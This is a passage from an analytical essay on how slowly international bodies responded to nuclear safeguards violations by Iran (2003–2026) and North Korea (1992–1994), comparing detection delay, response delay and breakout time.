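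Iran kept working at Natanz in the meantime. In June the Board asked Iran not to put uranium into the centrifuges. Within a week it had fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge, and on 19 August it began testing a cascade of ten, the Arms Control Association reported. By November it had a cascade of 164.

### Holding back the referral, November 2003 to February 2006

In November 2003, the United States wanted the Board to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Australia, South Korea and Japan supported this, but Britain, France and Germany prevented it. Their foreign ministers had gone to Tehran in October and, by Rouhani's account, promised to resist a referral if Iran fully disclosed its past work. Iran also agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The Board deplored Iran's concealment but did not formally find Iran in non-compliance.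 The Acronym Institute quotes the Board's warning that "any further serious Iranian failures" would lead to an emergency meeting.

The IAEA Board made its formal finding 22 months later, on 24 September 2005. It based the finding on breaches set out in the November 2003 report, so it had not been waiting for evidence. The Europeans had held back the referral as a bargaining tool while they urged Iran to give up enrichment altogether and sought what Langenbach describes as "objective guarantees" that the programme would remain peaceful.

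The negotiations failed in the summer of 2005. Mohammad-Reza Sa'idi, an Iranian nuclear official, complained in an interview translated by MEMRI that the European offer did not adequately address enrichment at Natanz or the conversion plant at Isfahan, which produces the gas for centrifuges. On 8 August Iran restarted the Isfahan plant.

The September resolution passed by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Russia and China were among the abstainers, according to leaked accounts. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* noted that the resolution did not specify when or under what circumstances the Board would refer Iran to the Security Council. The British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, said Iran was getting another opportunity to address the agency's concerns. This part of the delay comes closest to indecision, because the Board had found a violation without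 agreeing on what would trigger a referral. Still, the abstentions were a real obstacle, since either Russia or China could veto sanctions.

Iran ended the wait in January 2006, when it began removing the agency's seals from equipment at Natanz so that it could resume enrichment research. The Board held a special meeting and voted on 4 February to report Iran to the Security Council. This time Russia and China voted in favour.

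### From referral to sanctions, February to December 2006

The referral made Iran harder to monitor. Iran's parliament had passed a law in November requiring the government to end its voluntary cooperation if the Board referred the case. The Los Angeles Times (2006) obtained Iran's letter telling the IAEA to remove all surveillance beyond the legal minimum by mid-February. In April Iran offered a timetable for resolving the remaining questions if its case stayed with the agency.

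The Council's permanent members now had to choose a penalty. They first wanted to see whether Iran would comply with a formal demand, and in July the Council gave Iran until the end of August to suspend enrichment. Iran refused, and the members took almost four more months to agree on what UN News' *Iran continues nuclear enrichment in breach of Security Council call, UN reports* (2007) called "limited sanctions".

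Iran spent 2006 learning to run cascades. In February it tested ten linked centrifuges with uranium gas (Congressional Research Service, 2006). It also told the IAEA it would start installing the large plant's first 3,000 centrifuges in the last quarter of the year (China Daily, 2006). In April it announced that it had enriched uranium in a cascade of 164 centrifuges. It fed more gas into that cascade in June and July (IAEA, August 2006) and began testing a second in October. Apart from small test groups, Iran therefore had 328 centrifuges in working cascades when the sanctions came. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, cited by the Arms Control Association, estimated that these would need more than a dozen years to produce enough uranium for a bomb.

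The response was slow, and although it arrived long before Iran could make a weapon at Natanz, it did not stop the work. Between mid-August and early November 2006, Iran fed about 34 kilograms of gas into its centrifuges, according to the IAEA's report of November 2006. From then until mid-February 2007 it fed in another 66 kilograms, which raised the daily average from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 kilograms. By November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges, of which 3,936 were enriching uranium, according to agency figures in Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran*. Iklé had warned that a violator might absorb a penalty, as Iran did. Imposing the same sanctions a year earlier might have made little difference.

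### What the suspension stopped

The longest stage of the delay overlapped with Iran's suspension of enrichment, and critics, citing Rouhani's own words, think the Europeans wasted it. The Washington Times (2006) quoted him as saying that Iran was still installing equipment at Isfahan during the talks and that "by creating a tame situation, we could finish Isfahan". In a passage reproduced in USIP's *Rouhani in his own words*, he also claimed that Iran had agreed to suspend activities only where it had no technical problems. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Can Rouhani Deliver a Nuclear Deal?* took such remarks as a sign that he might again use negotiations to buy time. Defenders of the talks answer that the suspension was real and that inspectors verified it.

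Iran suspended enrichment work twice, and the first suspension was much looser. In November 2003 it told the IAEA that it would stop all activities at Natanz and would not produce feed material for enrichment. In May 2004 it denied having promised not to produce feed material. It had also agreed in February to stop making and assembling centrifuges, but three private companies continued to make components. After the IAEA's Board criticized it in June, Iran openly resumed making and assembling centrifuges. The IAEA reported in November 2004 that Natanz had 1,274 assembled centrifuge rotors, 135 of them new since the summer. Iran had refused to let inspectors seal the rotors, and the agency said its monitoring of the centrifuge work could not be considered effective.

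On 14 November 2004, Iran and the three European governments agreed to a second suspension, which covered conversion and centrifuge manufacturing as well as enrichment. Inspectors verified it within two weeks, except for 20 disputed sets of components that Iran wanted for research. ElBaradei (2004) reported in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* that Iran then allowed the agency to put these under surveillance.

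| Activity | November 2003 to June 2004 | July to mid-November 2004 | Late November 2004 to early August 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges at Natanz | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Making and assembling centrifuges | Partly stopped from spring 2004 | Resumed | Stopped |
| Converting uranium at Isfahan | Tests, yielding 40–45 kg of gas | Larger tests, yielding 3.5 tonnes of gas | Stopped |

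The critics are right that Iran used the first suspension to complete a step at Isfahan that it needed for large-scale enrichment. By mid-October 2004, inspectors had seen no sign that the larger tests there had produced any gas. But ElBaradei reported in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* that Iran made 3.5 tonnes before the second suspension took effect, apparently in little more than a month.

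Rouhani's remarks do not show that the second suspension was a sham, because he almost certainly made them before it began. A Tehran journal published the speech in September 2005, but it ends with his audience preparing to break a fast. If this was the Ramadan fast, he spoke no later than mid-November 2004. The work at Isfahan was not hidden either, because inspectors had been checking the plant's design and construction since 2000. Rouhani also had reason to exaggerate, as he was defending the talks to Iranians who thought he had conceded too much.

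His claim about technical problems fits Natanz badly. Iran had only just finished its first full cascade when it shut the cascade down in November 2003, and it still had to learn how to run one. The machines stood idle for more than two years. After removing the seals in January 2006, Iran needed about three months to enrich uranium in a cascade of that size.

Iran's own plans give a rough measure of how much time its enrichment program lost. In 2003 Iran expected to install all 1,000 pilot centrifuges by the end of the year and to start equipping the large plant in early 2005. By February 2006 it had postponed that start to the end of 2006, a delay of nearly two years, although technical trouble might have caused some of this anyway.

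If the Board would otherwise have referred Iran in November 2003, the talks postponed the referral by 26 months. They lengthened the response delay and the breakout time by similar amounts, so the enforcers neither gained nor lost much time from the suspension. The enforcers gained a better chance of agreement in the Council, while Iran gained the plant at Isfahan and time to prepare for sanctions.

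The threat of referral to the Security Council may have achieved more than the referral did. Rouhani recalled that in 2003 the United States was at the height of its confidence after its victory in Iraq, and that Iran was not ready to face the Council. He said Iran's leaders had already decided to suspend part of the programme even if the Europeans offered nothing. When the referral came in 2006, American troops were tied down in Iraq and Iran was better prepared.

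### Fordow: waiting to make the case

After Natanz was exposed, American agencies expected Iran to build another enrichment plant in secret, because inspectors would notice if it tried to make bomb material at Natanz. They found one at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Spy satellites had picked up signs of digging, according to Fox News. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough, by American estimates, to make material for one or two bombs a year. The American, British and French leaders announced its existence on 25 September 2009.

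That morning, officials said in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that they had known about the plant for several years. A reporter asked why they had not spoken up before it was nearly complete. They answered that such a building could have had many uses in its early stages, and that they had waited until Iran could not plausibly deny its purpose. They also wanted a case that other governments would believe. The Los Angeles Times (2009) suggested that the Bush administration had worried its false claims about Iraq would weaken any new accusation.

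It is unclear how much of the wait was deliberate. Officials at the briefing said they had information from the beginning that Iran intended to enrich uranium there. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, they didn't have evidence giving them "high confidence" until 2009. If so, most of those years count as detection delay, and the deliberate wait lasted only months. Over the summer of 2009, American officials asked their intelligence agencies to prepare a joint presentation with Britain and France. The officials planned to use it early in any talks with Iran.

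Iran then learned that the plant had been discovered, and on 21 September it sent the IAEA a short letter mentioning a new pilot plant. Because the allies had already prepared their evidence, they could brief the agency on 24 September and go public the next day. Obama told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the plant on 23 September, but he had not mentioned it to China's president, Hu Jintao, when they met the day before. Limiting the information to three governments had kept it secret, but China was still studying the evidence when the others were already asking for its support.

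The allies also had to show that Iran had broken a rule. Iran had announced in March 2007 that it no longer accepted the duty to report new plants at the design stage, and it claimed it had started building Fordow only in 2008. American officials insisted that construction had begun before the announcement, but Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) criticized them for refusing to give specific evidence. The IAEA held that Iran could not withdraw from the duty on its own, regardless of when construction began.

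Fordow was most useful to a weapons programme while it was secret, so exposing it was itself a response, and one that worked quickly. Inspectors visited in late October. The White House believed the plant was still at least a few months from operating, so waiting had done little harm if the aim was to end the secrecy. The delay did more harm if the aim was to get rid of the plant, because Iran kept the building, which was deep enough underground to make an air attack difficult. By August 2012 Iran had completed about 1,500 centrifuges there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran said to have expanded uranium enrichment capability* (2012), and the United States did not bomb the site until 2025.

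New Security Council sanctions followed in June 2010, less than nine months after the announcement. The Western governments first waited to see what Iran would offer at talks in Geneva on 1 October, and then needed Russian and Chinese votes, which they got. Meanwhile, Obama's end-of-2009 deadline for dealing with the issue passed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium towards 20% at Natanz (IAEA, 2011). Even so, the Council acted far sooner than it had over Natanz. It had already passed five resolutions on Iran, so governments could extend existing penalties without first arguing over whether the case belonged before the Council.

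| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | August 2002 in public, perhaps earlier in secret | Several years before 2009 |
| Confirmation | November 2003, when the Board accepted that Iran had committed breaches | 2009, by the United States, Britain and France |
| Decision | February 2006 to refer Iran; December 2006 to impose sanctions | Summer 2009 to prepare the disclosure; June 2010 to impose sanctions |
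| Action | Sanctions in December 2006, with no halt to enrichment by 2010 | Exposure in September 2009, sanctions in June 2010 |
| Out of reach | Not by 2010 | Secret operation, at least a few months after exposure |

The first sanctions over Natanz came 37 months after November 2003, but only 15 months after the formal finding of September 2005. The finding did not depend on anything the Board had learned between those two dates. A body that controls when it declares a violation can make its response look faster by delaying the declaration.

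## Iran, 2015–2026: an agreement with deadlines for response

After the long delay over Natanz, the governments that negotiated a nuclear deal with Iran agreed in advance how quickly they could answer a violation. Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China concluded the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. The UN Security Council endorsed it six days later in Resolution 2231. The negotiators limited enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to make the material for a bomb, and set the deadlines so that UN sanctions could return well within that year.

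Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits openly in July 2019. Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025 to start the procedure that restored UN sanctions, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

### A year's warning

American officials measured breakout as the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into a weapon, so their figure is a cautious estimate of the breakout time. Before the deal it was two or three months. To raise it to about a year, Iran accepted these limits:

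- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of its oldest type and all at Natanz, for ten years
- no enrichment above 3.67% uranium-235 for fifteen years
- a stock of no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride for fifteen years
- no enrichment at Fordow for fifteen years

A rough calculation shows why Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb under these limits. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, a country that starts with the permitted stock and adds natural uranium needs about 4,400 units for one bomb. If each of Iran's old centrifuges supplies 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them would take a little under twelve months.

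Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb goes into the first few per cent of enrichment. A country that already has uranium enriched to 60% needs only about 60 more units of work for a bomb, which the same 5,060 centrifuges could do in about five days, not counting the time to rearrange them. The limits on how much uranium Iran could hold and how far it could enrich it therefore mattered at least as much as the number of centrifuges.

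### From suspicion to sanctions in 89 days

Iran might also have cheated at a secret site, as it had before, so the deal set deadlines for giving inspectors access to suspect sites and for the other governments to act if Iran refused. A Joint Commission of eight members (the seven states and the European Union) handled disputes.

| Step | Time limit | Could Iran, Russia or China block it? |
|---|---|---|
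| The IAEA asks to visit a site and tries to agree on terms with Iran | 14 days | No, the dispute then goes to the Commission |
| The Commission decides what Iran must do | 7 days | No, five votes of eight are enough |
| Iran complies | 3 days | Iran could refuse, which would be grounds for a complaint |
| The Commission considers a complaint | 15 days | No, an extension needs consensus |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 days | No, for the same reason |
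| The Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | No |
| The Security Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 days | No, a veto would bring the sanctions back |

The steps add up to 89 days, or 65 if nobody disputes access. With a year of breakout time, the 89-day process leaves about nine months for the violation to be detected and the sanctions to take effect. The real margin was smaller, because the first deadline was counted from the IAEA's formal request for access, which followed an exchange of questions with no time limit. Critics also argued that 24 days would be enough for Iran to clear away small experiments. Iran's attempt to renovate the Kalaye workshop in 2003 suggests that traces of uranium are hard to remove, but work without nuclear material leaves fewer traces.

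The final step was snapback. In 2006 Russia or China could have vetoed the sanctions, but under Resolution 2231 a veto could not stop them from returning. Once a participant notified the Security Council of "significant non-performance", the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it did not, all six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force automatically.

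The United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution Iran needed to keep sanctions lifted, and a Russian or Chinese veto would only have helped restore them. A single government could therefore bring the sanctions back against the wishes of all the others, but only if a government sent the notice before the right to do so expired on 18 October 2025.

### Why snapback went unused for six years

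Inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits when President Donald Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. He restored American sanctions over the following six months. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them in steps, which it announced beforehand to press the Europeans for economic relief. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran's stock of enriched uranium had passed 300 kilograms and, a week later, that its enrichment had passed 3.67%.

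The detection delay was close to zero because Iran had publicized its violation, so almost all the time that followed counts as response delay. The Europeans sent their snapback notice on 28 August 2025, nearly 74 months after the first breach, and the procedure then took the planned 30 days.

Governments had tried twice before to use the deal's procedures. In January 2020 the three European states opened the dispute process but then let it continue with no end date. That August the United States notified the Council that it was invoking snapback. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the notice, arguing that the United States had left the deal. The drafters had ensured that no veto could block snapback, but they had not settled whether a state that had withdrawn could still use it.

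Iran went much further in 2021, when it began enriching to 20% in January and to 60% in April. In February it stopped applying the deal's additional inspection measures, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make the material for one bomb in about 12 days, compared with about a year in 2018.

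By then the 30-day snapback procedure took more than twice as long as the dash for weapons-grade uranium it was meant to prevent. Even if the Europeans had invoked snapback on the day Iran began, Iran could have finished enriching the uranium before the sanctions returned, though it would still have needed months or more to build a weapon.

The Europeans had reasons to wait. They blamed the American withdrawal for starting the crisis, and from 2021 they hoped that talks in Vienna would restore the deal. Snapback would have ended the deal for good, and Iran had threatened to respond by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Once the Europeans triggered snapback, they also could no longer use it as a threat.

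UN sanctions in 2019 or 2021 might not have changed Iran's behaviour. The American sanctions of 2018 were harsher than anything the Security Council had imposed, and Iran responded to them by enriching more. The delay is good evidence that governments may leave a fast procedure unused, but much weaker evidence that using it earlier would have worked.

### The June 2025 finding and the strikes

Meanwhile, the IAEA was pursuing a separate complaint about traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. In a joint statement published by the UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the UK, France, Germany and the United States said the questions had been unresolved for more than six years. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and sites amounted to non-compliance, according to the IAEA's *Implementation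 of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has stressed that the attack came less than 24 hours after the vote. He asked whether the agency was once again providing political cover for an attack, according to the Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*.

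Preparations for the operation began before the finding, so the finding did not set it in motion. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said on the day of the first strikes that he had ordered the destruction of the nuclear programme in November 2024 and had originally set a date at the end of April. Israeli agents had spent months smuggling drones into Iran. American preparations had begun even earlier. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that a small team had studied Fordow as a target for more than 15 years.

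The finding might still have affected which day Israel attacked, or made the attack easier to justify. But the date fits another deadline at least as well. Trump had given Iran 60 days to accept a new agreement, and he remarked that Israel had attacked on the 61st.

The four governments that sponsored the finding, three of which had no part in the bombing, also presented it as a step in diplomacy. They called it "an opportunity Iran should seize" in another joint statement, which the UK government published that June.

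It is also unclear which violation prompted the strikes. Netanyahu said that Iran could build a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. But in March Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had testified that American agencies did not think Iran was building one. Like Bush in 2007, Trump had evidence of a dangerous capability but no agreed finding of a weapons programme. Unlike Bush, he ordered strikes. The air force could carry out his decision quickly because it had prepared for it, and American bombers struck nine days after the Israeli campaign began.

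### Sanctions return

Snapback came after the bombing, although the negotiators had designed it for use long before anyone resorted to force. The Europeans acted mainly because the mechanism was about to expire. After 18 October, any new UN sanctions would again have needed Russian and Chinese consent. Russia was also due to take over the Security Council's presidency on 1 October, and supporters of snapback expected it to obstruct the process. JINSA's *Iran Nuclear Tracker September 2025 Quarterly Update* (2025), from an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, describes this concern. To complete the process before 1 October, the Europeans had to give notice by about the end of August.

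The Europeans offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 9 September Araghchi and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. The Europeans did not think this was enough. On 19 September only four Council members voted for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The six old resolutions came back into force on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

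The procedure worked as its drafters intended, since neither Russia nor China could stop it. But both refused to recognize the result, and together with Iran they maintain that the notice was invalid and that Resolution 2231 has expired. Sanctions are easier to evade when two permanent members of the Security Council reject them, so the date they legally returned is a poor guide to when they began to have a practical effect.

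Iran responded to the penalty by saying it would suspend the Cairo arrangement. It declared the arrangement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on the missing uranium.

### What the 2026 war hit

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present to advise on verification. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, referred to technical discussions expected in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

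Reports conflict over whether this second war damaged nuclear sites, partly because they describe different days. On 2 March Grossi told the Board that there was no sign of a hit on any nuclear facility, according to the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS's *IAEA no elevated radiation in countries around Iran* (2026). Satellite images a day later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA confirmed this damage, as Arab News' *IAEA confirms entrances to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant were bombed* (2026) reports.

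On 4 March the agency said that no facility containing nuclear material was damaged, according to Dawn's *No damage to facilities containing nuclear material in Iran* (2026). This is consistent with the damage to the entrances at Natanz if the agency did not count them as part of the facility.

The IAEA's June 2026 report settles the main question. It says that the attacks included "the sites of some nuclear facilities", and it lists what the agency knew by early June:

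- At Natanz, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings and later to other buildings that had no nuclear function.
- At Bushehr, Iran reported four attacks on the site of its nuclear power station. The agency saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.
- At Khondab, an attack on 27 March severely damaged the plant that makes heavy water. The agency does not class it as a nuclear facility, though others do.

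Iran also reported an attack on a plant near Ardakan that makes uranium concentrate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*. So the United States and Israel struck nuclear sites again in 2026, but the IAEA's list includes no new damage to a reactor or an enrichment hall. Most of the destruction of the enrichment programme happened in June 2025.

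The first phase of the war lasted 40 days. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that the two sides signed a memorandum in Islamabad in June and that the United States resumed its attacks three weeks later. He claimed the new attacks also hit safeguarded nuclear facilities but named none. Fighting was still going on in mid-November, when American aircraft struck a missile site on the Iranian island of Qeshm.

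### A finding that waited fifteen months

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025 and ordered the report on 9 September 2026, 454 days later. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement by the four sponsors of the referral, lists five meetings at which the Board chose to wait in order to give Iran another chance: June, September and November 2025, and March and June 2026. The sponsors concluded that waiting had produced no improvement.

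The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. The IAEA's report dates it to June 2025. The later date would make the finding a consequence of the strikes. The June 2026 resolution recalled the earlier finding and demanded that Iran account for its uranium.

The referral passed by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and 8 members abstaining. It had little practical effect because the old sanctions had already returned through snapback, and any new ones would need the consent of Russia and China, which are permanent members of the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in the Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

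| | Breaches of the 2015 deal | Undeclared material and sites |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | May 2019, when Iran announced its plans | 2019 or earlier |
| Confirmation | July 2019, by IAEA measurement | 12 June 2025, by the Board |
| Decision | 28 August 2025, the European notice | 9 September 2026, the referral |
| Action | 28 September 2025, when UN sanctions returned | None likely, given the Russian and Chinese vetoes |
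| Out of reach | Not reached by June 2025, though Iran was by then within weeks of a bomb's worth of uranium | Unknown |

Israel and the United States launched the air strikes on their own judgement of Iran's whole nuclear programme, without waiting for either procedure to finish, so the strikes fit in neither column.

### Who ended the inspections

When the bombing started in June 2025, the IAEA stopped its work in Iran and soon withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law lets the Supreme National Security Council withhold inspections until certain security conditions are met, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* explains.

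Some inspections resumed that August. By late February 2026 the agency had visited every declared facility that the 2025 strikes had not hit, except a power station in early construction. It had visited none of the bombed facilities. The second war stopped all inspections again, and since then inspectors have returned only to Bushehr, in June and September 2026.

Iran blames the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge, the agency's unbroken record of where the uranium is and how much there is. Najafi told the Board that the loss was "a direct consequence of the unlawful war". He argued that no country could open its facilities to inspectors while under attack and facing threats of more. He cited two rules of treaty law that allow a state to suspend an obligation, one when events make it impossible to perform and the other when circumstances fundamentally change. He also pointed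 out that the agency had been the first to stop the inspections.

In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four Western governments reply that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They accept that safety concerns affected the agency's work. But they cite the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents inspections of the bombed facilities, and say the agency could return at short notice.

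Iran is right that the June 2025 attack stopped the inspections. On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency arranged to visit the plant but cancelled because of the attack the next day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

The claim of impossibility explains Iran's conduct since then less well. Iran has refused to send a written report on the uranium at the bombed sites, although preparing one would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. The agency also offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, but Iran did not agree.

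Iran made a better argument in its letter of 2 February 2026, where it said that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". If Iran told the agency where the uranium was, Israel and the United States might also learn where to bomb. Iran repeated the point in November, when it told the agency that inspections could not resume under the threat of American attack, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Grossi proposed to the Board on 18 November that inspectors return through "gradual, technical steps".

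### What the bombing gained and cost

The strikes of June 2025 did far more immediate damage to Iran's enrichment programme than any sanctions had. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. JINSA estimated that Iran had previously been able to turn its 60% stock into weapons-grade uranium in less than a month. Iran could no longer do that with its known plants, so its breakout time lengthened.

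The detection delay also grew. On the eve of the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and the agency had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By November 2026 the agency had not verified any of this stock for 17 months, although its detection goal for such material is one month.

Some of it is probably still underground. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to the Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, and has identified tunnels at Isfahan as a place where Iran stored such material. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) names Fordow and two other tunnel sites near Natanz as other possible locations.

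The missing stock is dangerous because it needs little further enrichment. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, even the 328 centrifuges that Iran was running in late 2006 could produce enough for a bomb in about two and a half months, instead of more than a dozen years. A secret plant of that size would be far smaller than Fordow, and nobody outside Iran can say whether one exists.

The strikes caused only part of this uncertainty. Inspectors had been unable to follow Iran's centrifuge production since February 2021, and in May 2025 the agency admitted that it lacked continuity of knowledge about the state of the programme, as Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes. Iran had also cut back inspections in 2006 and 2021 in response to non-military pressure. Any penalty can reduce the enforcers' ability to monitor if the violator controls the inspectors'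 access. But before June 2025 inspectors were still tracking the enriched uranium itself, and they lost sight of it because of the bombing and Iran's refusal to let them return.

Israel did not face a comparable problem in Syria, because after it bombed an apparently unfuelled reactor, little of the known project remained to track. In Iran the attackers destroyed fixed plants, but the uranium could be moved by truck. A later response to Iran has to rely on satellites or on national intelligence, which other governments may not accept. In early February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrances at Isfahan in satellite images and asked to inspect the uranium inside. Iran refused the same day, and the agency could not establish what the vehicles were doing.

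## North Korea, 1992–2006: a response that outlasted the time available

In 1992, IAEA inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration within three months of receiving it. But North Korea kept whatever plutonium it had hidden, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. In between, the United States twice had to decide what to do about used reactor fuel that contained enough plutonium for several more bombs. In 1994 it got the fuel frozen under inspection in about six weeks. In 2003 North Korea extracted the plutonium from the same fuel before talks among the governments concerned had begun.

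### How the samples exposed the declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not bring the required safeguards agreement into force until 10 April 1992, nearly five years late (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). By then its reactor at Yongbyon had been running for six years.

In May 1992 North Korea told the agency that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. According to IPPNW (2023), a federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, North Korea claimed to have removed the rods while the reactor was shut down for about 100 days in 1989. The CIA assumed that it had unloaded much of the core.

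Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle newly purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how laboratories in Europe and the United States used these samples to check North Korea's account.

Inspectors dated the plutonium separation by measuring americium. Reactor plutonium includes plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, and after three years about 16. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, all the residue in the glove boxes should have dated from that year. Instead, it showed separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

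The laboratories also measured plutonium-240, whose share of the plutonium rises the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Its share in the waste differed from its share in the declared plutonium, so North Korea must have processed other fuel. The measurements also implied that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed and had therefore yielded more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought its explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

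The samples proved the declaration false but did not show how much plutonium was missing. North Korea had hidden a few tens of grams at most if the extra fuel came from a small Soviet-supplied research reactor, but the amount could be several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. Albright reported an estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs, but warned that such figures might be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate the danger.

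### The demand for a special inspection

Testing more waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellite photographs showed two apparent waste sites near the separation plant. North Korea had disguised both, covering one with earth and landscaping it, and piling soil around the lower floor of a two-storey building at the other. Inspectors who visited the building in September 1992, before they had the photographs, saw a one-storey building under military control. North Korea refused to let them return.

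On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, formally requested access to both sites under a rule that allows "special inspections" in addition to routine ones. The Board backed him on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the treaty. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that the Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, about nine months after the first inconsistencies emerged.

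The Security Council responded on 11 May by voting to "invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, and China abstained even on that. American negotiators persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal a month later, one day before it was due to take effect.

Faster action in 1993 would probably not have recovered the missing plutonium. North Korea had separated it by 1991, before inspectors arrived, and a few kilograms are easy to hide. Detection took at least as long as the breakout time for a first bomb or two.

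### Unloading the reactor

Inspectors could also check the declaration against the fuel still inside the reactor. If North Korea had replaced much of the core in 1989, many of the rods would show less irradiation than eight years of operation should have produced. Irradiation also varies with a rod's position, so inspectors wanted a few hundred rods from known places in the core.

In April 1994 North Korea announced that it had shut the reactor down to refuel it. On 12 May it told the agency that it had already begun unloading the fuel. It had said the work would take two months, but it worked around the clock with a new machine unknown to Western intelligence, and by 27 May almost half the fuel was out. Inspectors refused North Korea's offer to let them sample rods in the storage pond because they would not know where in the core each rod had been. On 2 June Blix wrote to the Security Council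 that the agency's ability to determine past diversion had been "seriously eroded".

In Frontline's *Robert Gallucci*, a 2003 television interview, the chief American negotiator said that North Korea had also shuffled the rods as it removed them. He thought that only analysing the waste or reconstructing the reactor's history could have established whether North Korea had lied. It was blocking the waste analysis, and in only three weeks it had made the reconstruction impossible.

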